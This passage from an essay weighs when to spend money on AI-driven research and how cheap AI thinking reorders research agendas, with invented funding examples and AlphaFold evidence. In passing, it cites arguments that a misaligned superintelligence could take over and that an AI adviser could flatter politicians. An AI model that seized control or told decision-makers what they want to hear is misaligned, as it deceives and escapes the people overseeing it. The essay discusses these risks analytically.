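| Saves the money and spends it all in one burst | 0.93 years |

A team that can switch models therefore finishes sooner by starting now than by waiting and then committing to a fixed capacity. Saving the budget and spending it all at once later is even faster, but only if the team can carry its budget over and the job divides perfectly among as many agents as the money can buy.

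All four figures are based on the assumptions that the team knows how big the job is, that today's models can do it as well as later ones, and that nobody learns anything useful by starting. The last assumption is often false, because a week of preliminary work may show that the question is badly posed or already answered, leaving no large job to postpone.

### What a delay saves and what it costs

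Funders usually care about cost as well as the finishing date. Let C be the current price of an analysis and V the value of having the answer for a year. Ignoring discounting (the lower value people put on money they will get later), the funder should wait as long as

g × C > V

which means as long as the yearly saving from delay exceeds the yearly value of having the answer.

If the price of a $1 million analysis falls 13-fold a year, it drops at first by about $7,000 a day. If the answer is worth $100,000 a year, or $274 a day, the funder should wait about 1.27 years. By then the price is about $39,000 and is falling by only $274 a day, so waiting longer would save less than it loses. Going without the answer for that long costs about $127,000, which brings the total to $166,000, still far less than $1 million. But if the answer is worth $3 million a year, each day of waiting loses about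 $8,200 to save $7,000, so the work should start at once.

The funder should buy this analysis now if the answer is worth more than about $2.56 million a year, and otherwise wait. In general, an answer is worth buying as soon as it would pay for itself within 4.7 months, which is the same 1/g as before.

V should include only benefits that depend on this team. If another group will publish the answer in April, getting it in January adds at most three months of benefit. V can also change over time. For example, a forecast of this winter's flu is worth very little next summer.

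One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* applies similar reasoning to people's own projects, such as software or a novel, which take many months while AI keeps improving. The calculation is harder for these projects because a novelist, for example, may value writing the novel as well as having it finished.

### Uncertain prices and serial work

Nobody knows g very precisely. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 to 1,000 each year. The table shows how the wait for the ten-year job changes across this range. The waits are the same for the $1 million analysis worth $100,000 a year, because it would also take ten years to pay for itself at today's price.

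| Yearly fall in price | Start at once if the job takes less than | Best wait for a ten-year job | Time until the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Moore's law) | 26 months | 3.3 years | 5.5 years |
| 3-fold | 11 months | 2.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 13-fold | 4.7 months | 1.27 years | 1.65 years |
| 1,000-fold | 1.7 months | 0.6 years | 0.8 years |

A moderate forecasting error causes a moderate delay. For example, a team that expects a 13-fold fall but gets a threefold one will start after 1.27 years and finish after about 3.8 years, about eight months later than it could have.

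Prices might also stop falling. *Simulations* (2012), a paper on the pitfalls of computer modelling, analyses the same waiting problem and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. This is a good reason to keep checking prices but not to start now, because the team can start when prices stop falling. However, the team may take months to notice, since prices often drop in jumps when companies release new models. A team with a deadline may wait for a lower price that never comes, then have too little time left to do the job at the old one.

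The rule can't be applied if no model can yet do the work, because there is no price to follow. The first model that can do it may also be too expensive to use, so a planner who waits for the ability may then have to wait again for the price to fall. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in December 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 for each hour of human work it replaced on the longest tasks it could complete with a 50% success rate, whereas a software engineer cost about $120 an hour. He cautioned that the prices he used might be too high.

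The finishing-time formula assumes that a team with 13 times the capacity works 13 times as fast. Serial work doesn't speed up with added capacity, so a team that waits a year to start it finishes a year later unless the models have also become faster.

Waiting can still save money on serial work, but less than it seems, because the later steps get cheaper while the project runs. Suppose an analysis would cost $1 million at today's prices, and its steps must be done in sequence, spread evenly over two years. If the team buys each step at the going price, it pays about $194,000 in total. It should start now if the answer is worth more than about $500,000 a year, which is a fifth of the threshold for a $1 million job it could do all at once.

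### What has to start early

Few projects consist only of thinking, so the practical decision is which parts to postpone. Suppose a coastal authority wants to know how a flood barrier affects a salt marsh. It needs five years of measurements, followed by an analysis that would cost $1 million today. Postponing the measurements would delay the answer and save no money, because boats and field staff aren't getting cheaper. The analysis has to wait for the measurements anyway, and even if the price of AI thinking fell only threefold a year, the analysis would cost about $4,000 by then.

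The authority should therefore start measuring now. It should also pay today's prices for the thinking needed for the design, because a badly chosen site could waste five years. Since analysis will be cheap later, it makes sense to record more than current methods can use, wherever an extra measurement adds little to the cost of the trip.

An irreversible decision also limits how long anyone can wait. If a government will approve or reject a dam in six months, an answer that arrives in seven is nearly worthless. Waiting a month before starting a $1 million analysis saves about $190,000. But if that month adds a 5% risk of missing the decision, and deciding without the answer would cost $10 million on average, the expected loss from waiting is $500,000.

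Many planners don't know which question they will need to answer, or when. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) discusses this for research on threats that could destroy humanity's future. Ord's main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness, meaning that research on a distant threat is more likely to be misdirected. Someone might spend ten years on the safety of self-improving AI and then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

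Ord gave four considerations that favour starting earlier. Changing course is more valuable the earlier it happens. A lasting improvement in someone's skills, or in how well an organisation works, brings benefits for longer if it comes sooner. Effort that brings in more people or money can multiply the effort available later. Some work also has serial depth, meaning that its stages must be done in order, as when builders must finish the structure of one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord was least sure about this last consideration, because examples from business suggested that it needed a head start of only a couple of years.

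He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction had ten times as much. Cheap AI gives people another reason to postpone specific research, because better tools are coming. It also weakens the case for recruiting many researchers years ahead just to have enough thinking available, since a funder can now buy that thinking in a week. The case for finding the right direction early is at least as strong as before, because a burst of work in the wrong direction can use up a lot of money before anyone objects.

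Ord made an exception for early research that helps people choose a direction or gives a new field credibility. One reader of the copy that the Global Priorities Project shared on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted a larger exception, arguing that concrete research teaches things that abstract planning never would, and that it is better than discussion at attracting people who want to do research rather than talk about it.

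The case for choosing a direction early is clearest for work that influences how AI develops, because if people leave that work to later AI, the current direction will determine what that AI is like. For example, a company has to decide what its model should do if a president gives it an order that may violate the constitution. If the company waits to ask a later model for advice, it will already have trained that model on some answer to the question, or on none.

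People's skills also take years to build. A burst of AI thinking that produces a thousand analyses of an outbreak in a week can't also produce an epidemiologist who can tell a minister which ones to believe. But the skill may arrive too late to be useful. Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), estimates this risk for a book, which he thinks takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. (By this he means AI that is doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong.) Even if the book would be worthless once such AI arrived, it would keep about 80% of its expected value.

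The same calculation applies to a doctorate, though AI might make a particular skill less valuable well before it transforms the world. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time once they take AI into account. He also points out that forecasts of AI's arrival are unreliable. Within five years, the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, for the arrival of artificial general intelligence went from about 50 years away to about 5. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* agrees that postponing all long-term work has a downside.

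### The argument for leaving hard questions to later AI

A more sweeping argument for waiting doesn't depend on prices. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* in order to answer it. They think AI may well improve itself until it far surpasses people at nearly all kinds of thinking. The argument goes that if this superintelligence has goals its makers didn't intend, it will take over and other preparations won't matter. If it is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend, people can ask it to solve their remaining problems. On this view, nobody needs to prepare now for anything except alignment.

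For any particular question, this argument needs six premises:

1. Nobody will need the answer before capable AI arrives.
2. Anything people could do with the answer today, they will still be able to do then.
3. The AI will find the answer far more easily than people can now.
4. People will be able to act on the answer soon after they get it.
5. The AI's answers will be honest and reliable.
6. The people who make the decisions will have access to those answers and be willing to use them.

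If all six are true, early work on the question achieves very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this sometimes happens. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for candidates by hand helps only until the AI arrives, and its results will far exceed the early ones. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, though they would like a few people to become experts in it.

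They reply that other challenges violate at least one premise. Most of the table's examples come from the version Forethought published.

| Example | Premise that fails |
|---|---|
| A small group uses moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country | Nobody needs the answer before capable AI arrives |
| AI distorts public debate before anyone can use AI to manage the problem | Nobody needs the answer before capable AI arrives |
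| Governments set lasting rules for autonomous weapons and outer space | People can still do later what they could do today |
| Rival countries could agree to share power while neither knows which will win | People can still do later what they could do today |
| A treaty takes years to negotiate, and officials take years to learn a subject | People can act soon after they get the answer |
| An AI adviser tells politicians what they want to hear | The AI's answers are honest and reliable |
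| Security rules keep civil servants from using the best models | Decision-makers have access to the answers and use them |

The seizure of power is probably the most convincing example, because the group would control whatever better AI came later and nobody else could ask that AI how to undo the damage. Rules can also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. People could sometimes keep an option open by postponing the decision. For instance, countries might agree that nobody will send settlement probes beyond the Solar System until there has been time to consult better AI.

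The agreement between rivals depends on neither side knowing who will win. If the United States and China each thought they might lose a race to superintelligence, both could prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one side has won, it has no reason to share. The two countries would therefore have to agree before the race is decided, and they may not be able to, because they would need a way to hold the winner to the agreement.

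People may also struggle to act on good advice quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. An excellent AI adviser would have helped, but Kennedy would still have needed time to understand its advice and persuade others to follow it.

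The reply rebuts the claim that everything except alignment can wait, but it gives less support to any particular research project. Civil servants who can't use the best models need new procurement rules more than they need a study, and a politician who prefers flattering advisers may not want an honest AI either. Someone who uses these examples to justify research now should be able to name the decision the research would change and say when people will make it.

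Help from AI also might not come in time. Suppose AI is equally likely to do a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer or to add nothing. An hour of work today is then worth about half what it would be if no help were coming. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, people should put in about half as much effort as they otherwise would, or about a tenth as much if they are 90% sure AI will help. So the prospect of better AI should reduce early work on a question, but it rarely justifies doing none.

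Ord thinks it is hard to be more than 90% sure that a question can be left to later AI, except for a few questions. People outside the AI companies may not have access to the best tools. The answer may be needed earlier than expected because others take time to accept it. AI may also become good at engineering long before it is good at philosophy.

### Answers that nobody can check

Even if AI becomes good at philosophy, people may find it hard to tell. Lean can check a proof and a trial can test a drug, but no test shows whether a digital mind would deserve legal rights or how much weight to give the interests of people who don't yet exist. These are among the questions people would most like to leave to later AI.

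In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. The post argues that progress could be fast because philosophy needs almost no experiments. It also argues that people know some things they can't verify, even though evolution selected them for reproduction and not for philosophical insight. If people acquired that ability as a side effect, AI might too. But an AI that starts from the wrong intuitions could reason its way to beliefs that are consistent but wrong.

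One proposal is for philosophers to judge the reasoning of AI models, for developers to use those judgements to train better models, and for the better models to judge the next generation. This relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. It fails if that stops being true at some level, or if equally skilful reasoning can lead to opposite conclusions. Small losses would also add up. If each of ten generations had a 95% chance of passing on sound judgement, the chance that all ten did would be about 60%.

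Carl Shulman, who studies advanced AI, proposed another method. Developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and math problems, and then ask the best performer about questions whose answers can't be checked. The weakness is that reasoning habits that work well in physics may not work well in ethics. For example, a preference for simple theories that fit the data doesn't settle whether suffering is bad.

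Bentham's Bulldog suggests using several methods and trusting the answers on which they agree. Agreement would be good evidence if the methods were independent, but models that learned from the same human writing could make the same mistakes, just as 10,000 copies of one agent can. People would also have to decide when to accept a surprising answer. They gain little from asking if they accept only conclusions that already seem right to them, but they have no protection against a capable AI's mistakes if they accept whatever it concludes.

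For these questions, leaving the work to later AI still requires some work now. People can collect difficult cases, record what careful thinkers conclude before they see an AI's answer, and compare different methods on problems whose answers will become known. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an AI could earn trust through a strong record in forecasting and other checkable subjects, and might then be trusted on more controversial ones. A record on one-month forecasts can build up within a year, but a record on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years, so anyone who wants one has reason to start collecting the forecasts now.

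## How cheaper thinking re-orders a research agenda

The waiting rule helps with the timing of a single project. A funder with several projects and a limited budget also has to decide which ones deserve money, and cheaper thinking can change their order. The argument starts from three premises:

1. The price of thinking is falling quickly.
2. The cost of experiments, waiting and permission is falling slowly or not at all.
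3. Projects differ in how much of their cost is thinking.

Cheap AI thinking makes some projects much cheaper and barely changes the cost of others, so their ranking by value per dollar can change. The ranking can also stay the same, because a project that is far enough ahead will stay ahead.

The value of a project can change too. A dataset is more useful when more people and agents have questions it could answer, which makes it a complement to cheap thinking. An answer that anyone can get for a few hundred dollars has little counterfactual value, meaning that the world would soon have had it anyway. With both effects included,

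value per dollar = (V × m × c) / (T/f + O)

where V is the project's value today, T is what its thinking costs today and O is everything else it costs. Thinking becomes f times cheaper, extra demand makes the project m times as valuable, and c is the share of the value that the world would miss if this team didn't do the work.

### Four invented projects

Suppose a funder is considering four projects. The first would try to prove a mathematical conjecture. The second would search medical records and the literature for new uses of approved drugs, then test the best candidates in a laboratory. The third would collect a long-term dataset, and the fourth would design and pilot a faster way to approve clinical trials. The figures are invented, and values and costs are in millions of dollars.

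| Project | Value | Thinking cost | Other costs | Value per dollar today | Thinking 100 times cheaper | Dataset and reform also worth 5 times more | Others would also soon do the easy work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 3 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Drug-reuse study | 60 | 18 | 6 | 2.5 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Long-term dataset | 80 | 5 | 45 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Trial-approval reform | 20 | 2 | 8 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

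The conjecture starts at the bottom of the list because it would cost $10.2 million and is worth only $3 million. Thinking makes up 98% of that cost, so when thinking becomes 100 times cheaper, the project costs $300,000 and moves to the top.

But thinking is just as cheap for everyone else. If the answer to the conjecture will be useful for ten years and another team would find it a year later, the funder's team adds only one year of use, or 10% of the value. That puts the conjecture last again. Because it needs almost nothing except thinking, it moves up the ranking when thinking gets cheaper for the funder and back down when rivals' thinking gets cheaper too. The drug study keeps half its value because rivals also need a laboratory, and the example assumes they would finish five years later.

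The dataset and the reform gain little from the lower price itself. Even if thinking were free, the dataset's value per dollar would rise by only 11% and the reform's by 25%. They move up the list because cheap thinking produces more questions to answer with the data and more candidate drugs waiting for trials.

If the price of thinking fell 13-fold a year, it would fall 100-fold in a little under two years. After the first year, the conjecture would rank above the dataset and the reform but still well below the drug study, at 3.1 to 8.1. It would rank first only once thinking was 91 times cheaper. The invented figure of $100,000 for the conjecture's thinking is plausible for 2026, since it lies between the cost of an average result in OpenAI's October collection and that of the Navier–Stokes run.

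All four projects together would cost $94 million today and about $60 million after the price of AI thinking falls. A funder with $60 million could then fund all four. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that cheap results make many more questions worth asking, so the funder would probably have to choose between other projects instead.

### When the order changes

The final ranking depends heavily on how much the dataset and the reform gain in value.

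| Assumptions, with thinking 100 times cheaper | Conjecture | Drug study | Dataset | Reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 1.0 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| Dataset and reform only double in value | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Dataset and reform gain nothing | 1.0 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| They gain fivefold, and nobody else would do the easy work | 10 | 9.7 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| They double, and others take half as much of the value | 5.5 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

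If the dataset and the reform gain no value, the projects stay in their original order, with the drug study first and the conjecture last. So in this example, a funder who expects rivals to do the easy work should reorder the list only if complements become more valuable. To pass the drug study, the reform has to roughly double in value, and the dataset has to become 2.7 times as valuable.

The example is less sensitive to how much the rivals do. With the fivefold gain, the conjecture still ranks below the dataset unless at least 89% of its value would be lost without this team. But if another group would soon collect half of what the dataset offers, the dataset's value per dollar would fall to 4.4, below the drug study's.

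### Evidence that complements gain value

Research projects clearly differ in how much thinking they need, as mathematics and drug trials show. Evidence that cheap AI thinking makes other work more valuable is harder to find.

The best evidence comes from AlphaFold. In July 2021, biologists got free predictions of hundreds of thousands of protein structures, each of which would have taken months or years to work out in a laboratory. Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that laboratories kept working out structures at about the same rate as before. More than 60% of the structures submitted near the end of the study used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so the laboratories weren't just finishing old projects.

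The predictions made some of these experiments easier. A common way to interpret X-ray data from a protein crystal is to start from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, this was often impossible for unusual proteins. By the end of the study, over half of the structures solved this way for proteins with no close experimental relative started from an AlphaFold prediction.

Hill and Stein then looked at other research on proteins, such as what they do and which diseases they affect. They compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with the 8% that already had one, which gained little from a prediction. Research on the first group grew by 16% to 25% relative to the second, and by more than 35% by 2024, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*. A shortage of structures seems to have been holding this research back.

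The number of experiments stayed flat in these results, so AlphaFold's predictions didn't replace experiments, at least at first, but this is well short of a fivefold gain. Hill and Stein also warn that structural biologists may keep doing experiments because that is what they are trained to do. Google DeepMind (2025) does report an Innovation Growth Lab finding that researchers who use AlphaFold submit over 40% more new experimental structures than other researchers. Some of that difference may reflect who chose to use AlphaFold, because another study that Hill and Stein cite found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it.

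Shared datasets have become more valuable over the past decade. The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) runs about 30 open collections of biological data. Frontier Economics' *Open Data* (2026) estimates that they now make possible research worth £6.3 billion a year, compared with £2.1 billion in the 2016 assessment, after inflation. Most of the growth came from more people using the data. The number of direct users rose from 198,000 to 520,000 over the same period, while the value per user rose by only about 14%. Agents could add to demand in the same way, but much of this growth happened before agents worked well.

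A threefold gain would be just enough to lift the invented dataset above the drug study. But the estimates behind that figure are uncertain, because they rely on a survey of users and EMBL-EBI commissioned the work. Users reported time savings worth £11.8 billion a year but said they would pay only £1.7 billion for access, a gap Frontier Economics attributes partly to their limited budgets. EMBL-EBI puts the benefits at 108 times the cost. That is an average for some of biology's most heavily used collections, so a funder shouldn't expect a new dataset to do as well.

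*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five consecutive runs in which an agent, given only a broad area, chose its own question and wrote a paper on it. The results suggest that such agents, too, concentrate on subjects with open data. DeBardeleben adds that measurements become more valuable as simulations multiply, because measurements show where the simulations can be trusted. He warns that a large archive with poor documentation of how its measurements were made may be less useful than a small, well-documented one.

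The reform comes first in the example, but nobody has measured how much more valuable such reforms become. Extra review capacity helps only if worthwhile trials are waiting. A board that can review 100 trials a year gains nothing from it if 80 worthwhile ones arrive, but a great deal if 500 do. AlphaFold hasn't yet lengthened that queue much. Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug research on the newly predicted proteins within three years, although their data were noisy and left out work that companies don't publish. A funder should therefore check that good trials are actually waiting for review before putting the reform first.

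### Evidence that others would do the work

The Navier–Stokes burst is an extreme case of low counterfactual value. When the run ended, OpenAI still believed, because of the rumour, that Buckmaster and Alpöge had also solved the problem. If they had, the run would have added almost nothing to what mathematicians were about to learn.

Terence Tao sees harm to the whole field. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he says that people are mining good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". He worries that a rumour can now bring so much AI effort to a problem that the original project never reaches its full potential, and that mathematicians will respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) asks people not to use AI to finish work whose main strategy someone else has announced in a seminar. If mathematicians follow that advice,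 a half-finished project will keep more of its counterfactual value, and they will risk less by talking about it.

Researchers outside mathematics have the same reason to think about what others will do. *Academia x Industry* (2026), on research into computer chips, advises them to work out which AI tools will appear without their help and reuse them, so that many groups don't make the same inventions in parallel. By the time a laboratory has spent two years writing its own data-analysis agent, a better one may be on sale.

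This reasoning can go wrong if every team leaves the conjecture for another to prove, because then nobody proves it and its value per dollar goes back up to 10. Using the 10% figure therefore requires some evidence that a rival exists. That evidence is easy to find for famous problems, because AI companies want to solve them. For an obscure problem that matters only to three engineers, the counterfactual value of a solution may be nearly its full value.

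### Small problems in bulk

The four projects are all large enough for a funder to consider individually, but cheap thinking can also make very small problems worth solving. Suppose an answer is worth $500 but would take a specialist a week, which costs about $2,000, so nobody should pay for it. If an agent can do the work for $20 and a specialist can check it in two hours at $50 an hour, the total is $120. Ten thousand such answers would be worth $5 million and cost $1.2 million. If each check took ten hours, each answer would cost $520, more than it is worth, so bulk work is most attractive when a machine can do the checking.

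The table of degree–diameter networks is a good example from 2026. Few institutions would pay a specialist to spend a week on one entry, but people using AI-assisted search could try many entries. The year's 192 new records covered only 80 entries. Each entry has one current record, so at least 112 of the new records, though improvements when they were set, had been beaten by early October.

A large batch of problems can also be used to compare methods, beyond the answers it produces. Tao suggested in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians could work on thousands of problems at once and study the results statistically. A thousand attempts with each of two methods could distinguish a 9% success rate from a 13% one, while a single solved problem gives little evidence of which method is better.

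Other jobs are small but never finished, such as rechecking old results whenever new data appear. *The second half of harness design* (2026) argues that such work becomes feasible when agents run continuously. If two results disagree, for example, an agent can reanalyse the data, propose an experiment and look for someone to run it. The agent also has to stop at the right point, because a job that costs $20 can still be a waste if it runs every hour.

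### Problems that need several fields

Some valuable problems have been neglected because no one person knew enough to attack them. As knowledge grows, each researcher can learn a smaller share of it and has to specialise more narrowly, which Jones calls the "burden of knowledge". Suppose a problem needs three subjects, each of which one mathematician in 100 knows well. If knowing one subject made a person no more likely to know the others, only one in a million would know all three. Three specialists could work together, but they would first have to realise that they needed one another.

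A model that has read widely in all three subjects doesn't need an introduction. The unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026, seems to have been a problem that called for this kind of breadth. One mathematician writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that the solution needed ideas from areas that most people working on the problem didn't know.

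The same mathematician thinks a well-known problem is rarely solved by a clever argument like this one. More often it needs a new theory, and many mathematicians spend their careers on long programmes instead of single problems. Wide reading helps most when the necessary ideas already exist in separate fields. Someone looking for such problems might start with those that specialists from another field have never seriously attempted.

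### Questions about a current project

In *Some Thoughts on AI and Research* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews advises his doctoral students on how to deal with uncertainty about AI. He argues that if models become better than people at all intellectual work, the skills students learn now will bring little return whichever ones they choose. He therefore advises them to plan for the cases in which the choice matters, and to invest in skills that are scarce and that models are bad at. In April 2026, he thought those included judgement and choosing problems.

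The table applies seven questions to two invented projects. In one, a doctoral student has spent two years trying to prove a bound in graph theory and has a year left. In the other, a laboratory is halfway through measuring how strongly 20,000 antibody variants bind to a virus, and plans to build a model that predicts binding once the measurements are done.

| Question | Graph theory | Antibodies |
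|---|---|---|
| How much of the *remaining* cost is thinking? | Nearly all | About a fifth |
| What would take just as long if thinking were free? | Learning the subject well | Making and measuring the variants |
| Who else could do it, and how soon? | Anyone with a good enough model, perhaps in the next scan of open problems | Few laboratories could make the measurements, but many people could build the model |
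| Who will need the result more when thinking is cheap? | Few people, unless other theorems depend on it | Anyone who designs antibodies or trains models to do so |
| What does it cost to check? | Little, if a model can write the proof in Lean | A new measurement for each prediction |
| Could it be part of a batch, or does it need another field? | Agents could try a whole family of similar bounds | The model may need ideas from physics about flexible molecules |
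| What would be left if someone published the answer tomorrow? | The student's training and understanding | The measurements, but little of the model's value |

The student should probably first give the problem to the best available model, which might cost a few hundred dollars. If the model proves the bound, the student can no longer claim the theorem but has a year to explain the proof, generalise it or find uses for it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts people who help others understand a solution as contributors to mathematics, alongside those who build the tools and those who solve problems with them.

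If the model fails to find a proof, the problem is probably harder than the student hoped. But rivals with the same model will probably fail too, so the student's work would make more difference if it led to a proof. The student may reasonably carry on, especially with an idea the model didn't try.

The decision also depends on what the project is for. Baker (2026) says in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that mathematicians have long used some of their aims as proxies for others, without thinking clearly about the differences. Working on a bound that a model has already proved may still be worthwhile if the main aim is to train a mathematician, but the student needs a new problem if the main aim is to produce a theorem.

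The antibody laboratory should keep measuring and spend much less on the model. Suppose it has $2 million left and has set aside $400,000 for thinking. If thinking becomes 100 times cheaper, the laboratory can move $396,000 to measurements and make about 25% more of them. It could also record how much of each variant the cells produce and how well it folds, which would make a failure to bind easier to interpret.

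Publishing the data early would help too. Ding calls results that are waiting for a paper temporarily "dark", because other laboratories may repeat failed experiments in the meantime. Someone else might use the data to build the model first, but somebody will probably build a better one within a year or two anyway, and they can't do it without the measurements.

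## How the tools influence which questions get asked

A researcher can only compare projects that somebody has already thought of. The available tools influence which ideas come up and which ones people take seriously. Cheap AI thinking could let researchers pursue important questions they could never afford to study before, or it could draw them towards questions that AI handles well.

### Worth pursuing and easy to pursue

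Philosophers of science use the word "pursuitworthiness" for whatever makes an idea worth working on before anyone knows if it is true. In 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for the earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. They didn't find it, but the search was worth making.

Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, distinguish generating ideas, deciding which to pursue and accepting some as knowledge. They think AI may most affect the second, although most discussion concerns the other two. When choosing what to pursue, researchers usually ask whether an idea is plausible, interesting and consistent with the evidence, whether it would explain or unify other findings, and what resources it would take. Peirce wrote that hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood" and that testing each one takes so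 many resources that economy has to come first.

Few fields write these criteria down, and Ting and colleagues worry that unstated criteria will drift towards what AI makes easy. For example, an astronomer might have one important question that needs two years of new observations, and a minor one about an old archive that used to need two years of analysis. If AI cuts the analysis to a day, the minor question is worth a day. But there will be another archive question the next day, also quick enough to justify itself, and if this continues the astronomer may never apply for telescope time. A department is more likely to notice this if it has agreed how much effort should go into new observations than if it relies on habit.

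Low cost is a good reason to answer a question, but it isn't evidence that the answer matters. One way to check is to ask whether anyone would use the answer if it were free.

### Careers and topics among scientists who use AI

The largest study of AI's effect on research topics is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes mathematics and computer science, where researchers develop AI methods themselves.

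The study used a language model called BERT, trained to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. It identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total. Three experts labelled each of 1,320 sample papers, and the model scored 0.875 against their labels on a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed papers, where 1 is perfect.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.3 years on average to lead a project, compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't. AI projects also had smaller teams, with about two junior members instead of nearly three.

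AI papers covered a narrower range of topics than other papers. Hao and colleagues used another language model to turn each paper into a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from a field, measured the distance from each group's centre to its most distant paper, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. Their range was narrower in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

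Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds", in which people work on nearly the same thing without knowing it. In their analysis, a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority explained almost none of why AI use was concentrated in some topics, while the availability of data seemed to matter a good deal.

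The study doesn't show that science as a whole became narrower. It compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers are less than 1% of the total. If scientists wrote the AI papers in addition to everything else, the total range of topics can't have shrunk. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, so their abstracts may look alike even when their subjects differ.

The career results have a similar problem, because the study counts scientists as AI users if they have published an AI paper, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with three papers would have a 2% chance of counting as a user, and one with 30 papers a 20% chance. AI users still had an advantage when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused it.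 Most of their data also come from before language models, when using AI usually meant training a program to find patterns in a large dataset. Early results for newer AI look similar, but a tool that reads papers and writes code may have different effects from one that classifies images.

### Problems with a number to optimise

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI will keep favouring problems that come with a numerical score, because AI methods work by improving one. The paper connects this with the McNamara fallacy, named after the US defence secretary during the Vietnam War. People who commit it measure what is easy to measure, disregard the rest, and end up believing that the rest doesn't exist.

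Bisht and colleagues use batteries as their main example. AI can propose solid electrolytes with high conductivity, because researchers can calculate conductivity. A useful electrolyte must also stay stable where it touches the electrodes, be cheap to manufacture, and be recyclable. Someone who knows the field has to decide which of these properties is limiting progress on batteries. If that person picks conductivity because the software can optimise it, the software's capabilities have in effect determined the research programme. Bisht and colleagues call this "technology-push", where people look for uses for a tool, and contrast it with "demand-pull", where they start from a need and build a tool for it.

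Slow human thinking also biased which questions got asked, because people avoided unfashionable or risky ones when a single question could take up ten years of a career. OpenAI's scan of open problems included many that a sensible student would not have risked working on. Agents can also turn vague questions into measurable ones, for instance by reading thousands of interviews and coding the answers, although a poor measure would bring back the McNamara fallacy.

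AlphaFold is a good test of these arguments because biologists received its predictions almost overnight. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) follows 530,495 proteins and compares those that AlphaFold predicted confidently with those it predicted poorly. When a protein had a confident prediction along its whole length, laboratories deposited 41% more experimental structures of it than they otherwise would have. For proteins that already had an experimental structure, deposits of further structures rose by 64%. Deposits of first structures didn't rise, and most of the proteins that were solved for the first time were close relatives of solved ones. Laboratories produced more structures showing proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules, and fewer from unexplored protein families.

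Other studies of AlphaFold found that research broadened. Hill and Stein found growth in basic research on proteins without earlier structures, which they call a "floodlight" effect. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tracked 245,396 experimental structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold's release. Hill and Stein also cite a study by Qian, who found that structural biologists moved away from well-predicted proteins, especially proteins that few other researchers needed.

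Some of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. The 41% is a difference between two groups of proteins, so the total could still be flat if laboratories moved work between the groups. Hill and Stein's floodlight effect concerns biologists who use structures, while Mohnen and Gans studied those who produce them. AlphaFold gave users the structures they had been missing. Its predictions made detailed follow-up experiments easier for producers, but made a first rough structure less valuable. The studies of producers still conflict, so it is too early to say that AlphaFold narrowed producers' work.

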